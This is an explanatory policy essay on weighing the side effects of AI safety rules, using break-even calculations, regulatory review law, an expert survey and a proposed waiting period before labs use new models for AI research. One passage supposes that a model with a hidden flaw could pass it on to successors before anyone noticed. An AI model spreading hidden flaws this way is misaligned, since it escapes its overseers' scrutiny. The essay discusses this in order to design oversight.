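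It is difficult to estimate the harm a rule might cause before people have responded to it, but a break-even calculation often helps. Suppose that 10,000 people use a chatbot and that 1% of them do harm with it each year. A new rule requires filters that halve this rate, but people who move to an unfiltered model do harm at a rate of 2%. If nobody moves, the rule prevents 50 of the 100 cases. It does net harm only if more than a third of all users move, which officials may be able to rule out without an exact forecast. They should also ask who would move. If the 100 people who do harm are the first to leave, the rule may achieve nothing even though only 1% of users have left.

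Comparing designs can reveal a less disruptive way to get nearly the same protection. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that wants more computing power for safety research. The company can take it from customers, which worsens their service, or from research that makes AI more capable, which delays progress. In the main version of the model, taking it from customers and using most of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule that also cuts capability research does at most one percentage point better. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a policymaker who considered only slowing capability research would miss this option.

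### What American and European rules already require

In the United States, the main guidance is Circular A-4, which the White House issued in 2003 for agencies that write major regulations. Under the circular, agencies should compare alternatives and look for countervailing risks and "ancillary benefits" (good side effects). Evidence about these side effects has to meet the same standard as evidence about direct costs and benefits. The circular also recommends break-even calculations where agencies lack good numbers.

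The Biden administration revised OMB Circular A-4 in 2023, but the Trump administration rescinded that version in January 2025 and restored the 2003 text. *Guidance is not enough* (Robinson, 2025) discusses the 2023 version. PolicyRisk's web guide *OMB Circular A-4*, updated in May 2026, describes the circular as current. *Leiserson & Bryant* (Speck, 2026) reports that in November two writers from the Tax Law Center were still arguing that tax rules should be exempt from the White House's cost-benefit requirements.

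The circular applies only to federal agencies, so Congress can pass an AI law and companies can change their safety policies without any such analysis. It also doesn't guarantee a balanced analysis. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, the law professor Dan Farber (2026) argues that agencies are now overlooking key benefits of the rules they are repealing.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on later reviews. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The report must include how many companies have entered the market and how many of them are small, which could reveal whether the rules are concentrating the industry. But four years is a long time to wait for those figures when leading developers release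 several models a year.

If nobody acts on a review, the rule stays in force. An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide, but they may renew the rule out of habit. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to share insurers' losses for three years, and has extended it at least four times. A useful rule may also lapse because the legislature is deadlocked. One compromise is to let a rule continue past its expiry date only if an independent body has published an evaluation of it and lawmakers have voted on the result.

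### What 76 experts thought would work

Policymakers often turn to experts for estimates. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures against four dangers: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of experts who agreed that a measure would reduce one of these dangers.

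| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% |
| Halting when a model crosses a danger threshold set by a third party | 51–78% |

At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

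The survey is much less informative about side effects. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. These assumptions exclude evasion and box-ticking, two of the responses policymakers most need to know about. The ratings also leave out most costs, and Uuk and colleagues warn that experts who thought a measure would work did not necessarily want governments to adopt it.

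The experts' written comments do mention drawbacks. One feared that the volume of incident reports would overwhelm the people reading them. Several thought that companies assessing their own models would be inclined to release them, and others said that filtering training data could make models less capable.

A quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey. People from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of those who responded, or about six people. People who work at AI companies have an interest in the outcome, but they also know best how a company would respond to a rule. A follow-up survey could ask them how a company under pressure would comply at the lowest cost, and ask outside experts whether complying that way would still reduce the danger.

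### Which lessons from 1999 apply to AI?

The Federal Reserve built several limits into its emergency lending for the year 2000. It charged more than the market rate, demanded collateral, published figures and announced an end date.

The high price gave banks a reason to look for private loans first. A regulator could similarly charge for exemptions from an AI safety rule, so that developers would ask for one only when they had a strong reason. A price can also discourage the dangerous activity itself. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a progressive tax on the computing power that companies use for research and development. A tax suits harms that grow gradually. The essay would add a hard cap to guard against sudden disasters, since a rich company might just pay the tax.

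Collateral would not protect against AI failures as well as it protected the Fed's loans. If a borrower had defaulted, the Fed could have recovered its money by selling the bonds it held as collateral, but no AI developer can pledge enough to cover a catastrophe. A deposit could still discourage cheating. If a developer had a 50% chance of being caught and would then forfeit $1 billion, cheating would lose it $500 million on average, so it would come out ahead only if it gained more than that by cheating.

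The practice of publishing figures transfers well to AI, except where the figures would help attackers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that AI companies publish audited figures every two weeks showing how much computing power they use for customers, for safety and for making models more capable. It proposes publishing them where false statements carry real penalties, such as in financial reports.

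The Fed's end date is harder to copy for AI. The Fed could choose April 2000 because it knew when the danger would pass, but nobody knows when the most dangerous period in AI will begin or end. A long fixed pause could therefore start too early and end too soon. The forum essay argues for adjustable restrictions instead, such as a cap that rises at a rate the regulator can change. An AI rule can still have a fixed review date.

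The Fed also had quick feedback, because interest rates showed every day whether lenders were nervous. An AI regulator will have to develop its own indicators of trouble.

### Trying the procedure on a waiting period

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better AI models. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

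Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small trial of the idea. Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) reports that the new model is still available for safety and security work during the wait. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

The wait is meant to reduce the risk that AI systems improve their successors faster than people can understand the results. A model with a hidden flaw might pass it on to the next model before anyone noticed, and the wait gives evaluators time to look for such flaws. A good side effect could be that safety researchers get to use the best model before capability researchers do.

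Lifland reports a forecast that the proposed law would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months if it started in January 2027 and covered even small improvements. AI that could do nearly all office work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later than it otherwise would. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All these figures are very uncertain.

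Competitors, the company's own researchers, and officials who want to believe the problem is under control all have an obvious reason to respond.

| Response | Warning sign | Change of design |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals gain ground | The lead over developers outside the rule shrinks faster than before | Cover every frontier developer in the country, and let the agency shorten the wait if the lead falls below a set level |
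| Companies relabel models or research to avoid the wait | Many models score just below the trigger, or "safety" work grows suddenly when a wait begins | Compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, and audit how companies use new models |
| The wait creates false reassurance | Companies or officials cite it when they relax other safeguards, or waits end with tests unfinished | End the wait only when the minimum time has passed and evaluators have finished |

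#### Rivals gaining ground

If Chinese developers were not delayed, a two-month delay for American developers would use up between a sixth and a third of an American lead of 6 to 12 months, and a five-month delay could use up most of it.

That assumption is probably too pessimistic. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which a short delay would not remove. It also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips or export controls failed. The agency should therefore track chip supplies as well as the quality of each country's models.

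Domestic rivals are mainly a problem for Anthropic's voluntary trial, because a law would bind them too. But a law that restricted only the company that trained the model could still favour its rivals. If that company sold access on the first day, a competitor could use the model for its own research while the developer was still waiting to do so. The rule should cover every frontier developer that uses the model.

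#### Relabelled models and research

Amodei's proposal applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to define "significantly". Suppose a wait begins whenever a model scores at least 10% higher than the one before. A company could release five models, each 9% better than the last, and end up with one that was 54% better without waiting. If the rule instead compared each model with the last one that had completed a wait, the second of the five would trigger a wait.

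A company might also keep improving an old model and claim that the waiting period had ended months ago. To prevent this, a rule can limit the capability of the models researchers use as well as their age. Under one definition in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), researchers could use only models no more capable than those the company had trained a set number of months earlier.

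The exemption for safety work gives companies another way around the rule, because some research makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They would also have companies log which model each job used, so an auditor could check whether a new model had done forbidden work during the wait.

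In Dean and Larsen's scheme, companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects they had classified as non-capability work. The projects would be chosen at random, with each one's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. If 10% of that computing power was going to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. At 2%, the chance would be 45%, but four samples would raise it to 91%. These figures assume that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description. Dean and Larsen accept that executives could lie, or that staff could conspire without the executives' knowledge, which is another reason for real penalties.

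#### False reassurance

Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits would then add only 84 days of scrutiny over the whole process. The gain would be even smaller if Anthropic would have tested each model for two weeks anyway before using it.

A short trial can still be worth running if people learn from it. Before each wait, Anthropic could record which capability projects would have used the new model and when. Evaluators could then publish how many serious faults they found each day. If they were still finding serious faults at the end, the next wait should be longer. If they found none in the last few days, the tests might have been poor, so someone should plant known faults in advance and see whether the evaluators find them. After three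 new models or one year, whichever comes first, reviewers could decide whether to extend, redesign or end the trial.

The review should compare waiting periods with other ways of slowing down. elifland and romeo think a cap on computing power for capability research would be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would prefer both if that were politically possible. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would matter more over the long term. Parekh reports in a second newsletter article that, for pacing AI more generally, Amodei now prefers limits based on capability and safety because they reward companies for making models safer.

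### When warnings become an excuse for doing nothing

Opponents can use the same procedure to block almost any rule, since every rule has side effects. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman identified three arguments that people had used against reform for two centuries: that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve (*perversity*), that it will change nothing (*futility*), and that it will endanger something valuable that society already has (*jeopardy*). Critics of poor relief in England, for example, used the perversity argument when they claimed that relief created more poverty by rewarding idleness.

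For a safety rule, perversity means that the rule backfires, and futility means that its benefit is fully offset. A critic cannot predict both for the same rule without contradiction. Jeopardy covers other kinds of harm, such as a loss of privacy.

Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but he objected to treating this as the normal result and assuming it without evidence. He also noticed that reformers have their own stock arguments, including the claim that any delay will bring disaster. If an argument has often been misused, that is a reason to check it carefully, but it may still be true in a new case.

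Under the strongest version of the *precautionary principle*, governments should act against a possible danger even when the evidence is weak. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version, taken literally, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. For example, slow approval of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but also keeps useful drugs from people who need them. The principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

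Sunstein's argument applies equally to a government that refuses to regulate AI until it has ruled out every side effect, because that government accepts the target risk while it waits. He still favours precautions against possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments also consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

Whether a government should study a measure before adopting it depends partly on whether it can undo the measure later. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of preventing 10 units of harm a month and a 20% chance of adding 5. On average, it would prevent a net 7 units a month. If the government first studied the rule for a year, it would learn whether the rule works and adopt it only if it did. The average would then be 8 units a month after that year.

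If the government could never repeal the rule, the study would be worthwhile only if the rule would otherwise last more than eight years, because the extra unit a month would take that long to make up for the lost year. If the government could easily repeal the rule, and would learn as much from a year of experience as from the study, it should adopt the rule now and review it after a year.

Some effects of a rule are hard to undo even if the rule is easy to repeal. A small company that closed because it could not afford an audit may never reopen. Inaction can also have irreversible effects, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Officials can reduce the harm from delay by comparing policy designs before they need one. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has yet settled what slowing AI down would mean in practice, and that unprepared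 policymakers may choose a flawed version.

### What a claim of backfire must show

A prediction of backfire is a strong reason to reject a measure if its supporters can show four things:

- who will respond, what they will gain, and how their response will cause harm
- that they will respond because of the measure, and would not have done the same anyway
- that the added harm will exceed the benefit, after counting good side effects
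- that no affordable change of design would remove most of the harm

Before a measure takes effect, its supporters and critics both have to rely on forecasts and on evidence from similar measures. Policymakers should hold them to the same standard. If they count a small chance that the measure will prevent a catastrophe, they should also count a small chance that it will cause one.

Lawmakers do not need proof that a safety rule has backfired before changing it, if the change would impose little burden. For example, nobody has shown that a minimum safety standard for specialist AI firms has made real products less safe, but the mechanism is plausible, and lawmakers could guard against it by also setting a minimum standard for developers of general-purpose AI.

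AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* shows how to state a claim so that others can test it. It examines the worry that limiting the computing power used to train AI would lead to faster progress later. This would happen if and only if either the limit ended suddenly or companies evaded it, and progress could then largely catch up with where it would have been without the limit. Researchers can investigate both conditions.

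The claim that a waiting period would give China the lead in AI passes only part of the test. Its proponents identify the rivals who would gain and explain how, but nobody has shown that losing a few months of the lead would do more harm than the extra scrutiny would prevent. An agency that could shorten the wait could also limit the loss. On present evidence, the claim justifies measuring the lead regularly but only weakly supports rejecting the waiting period.
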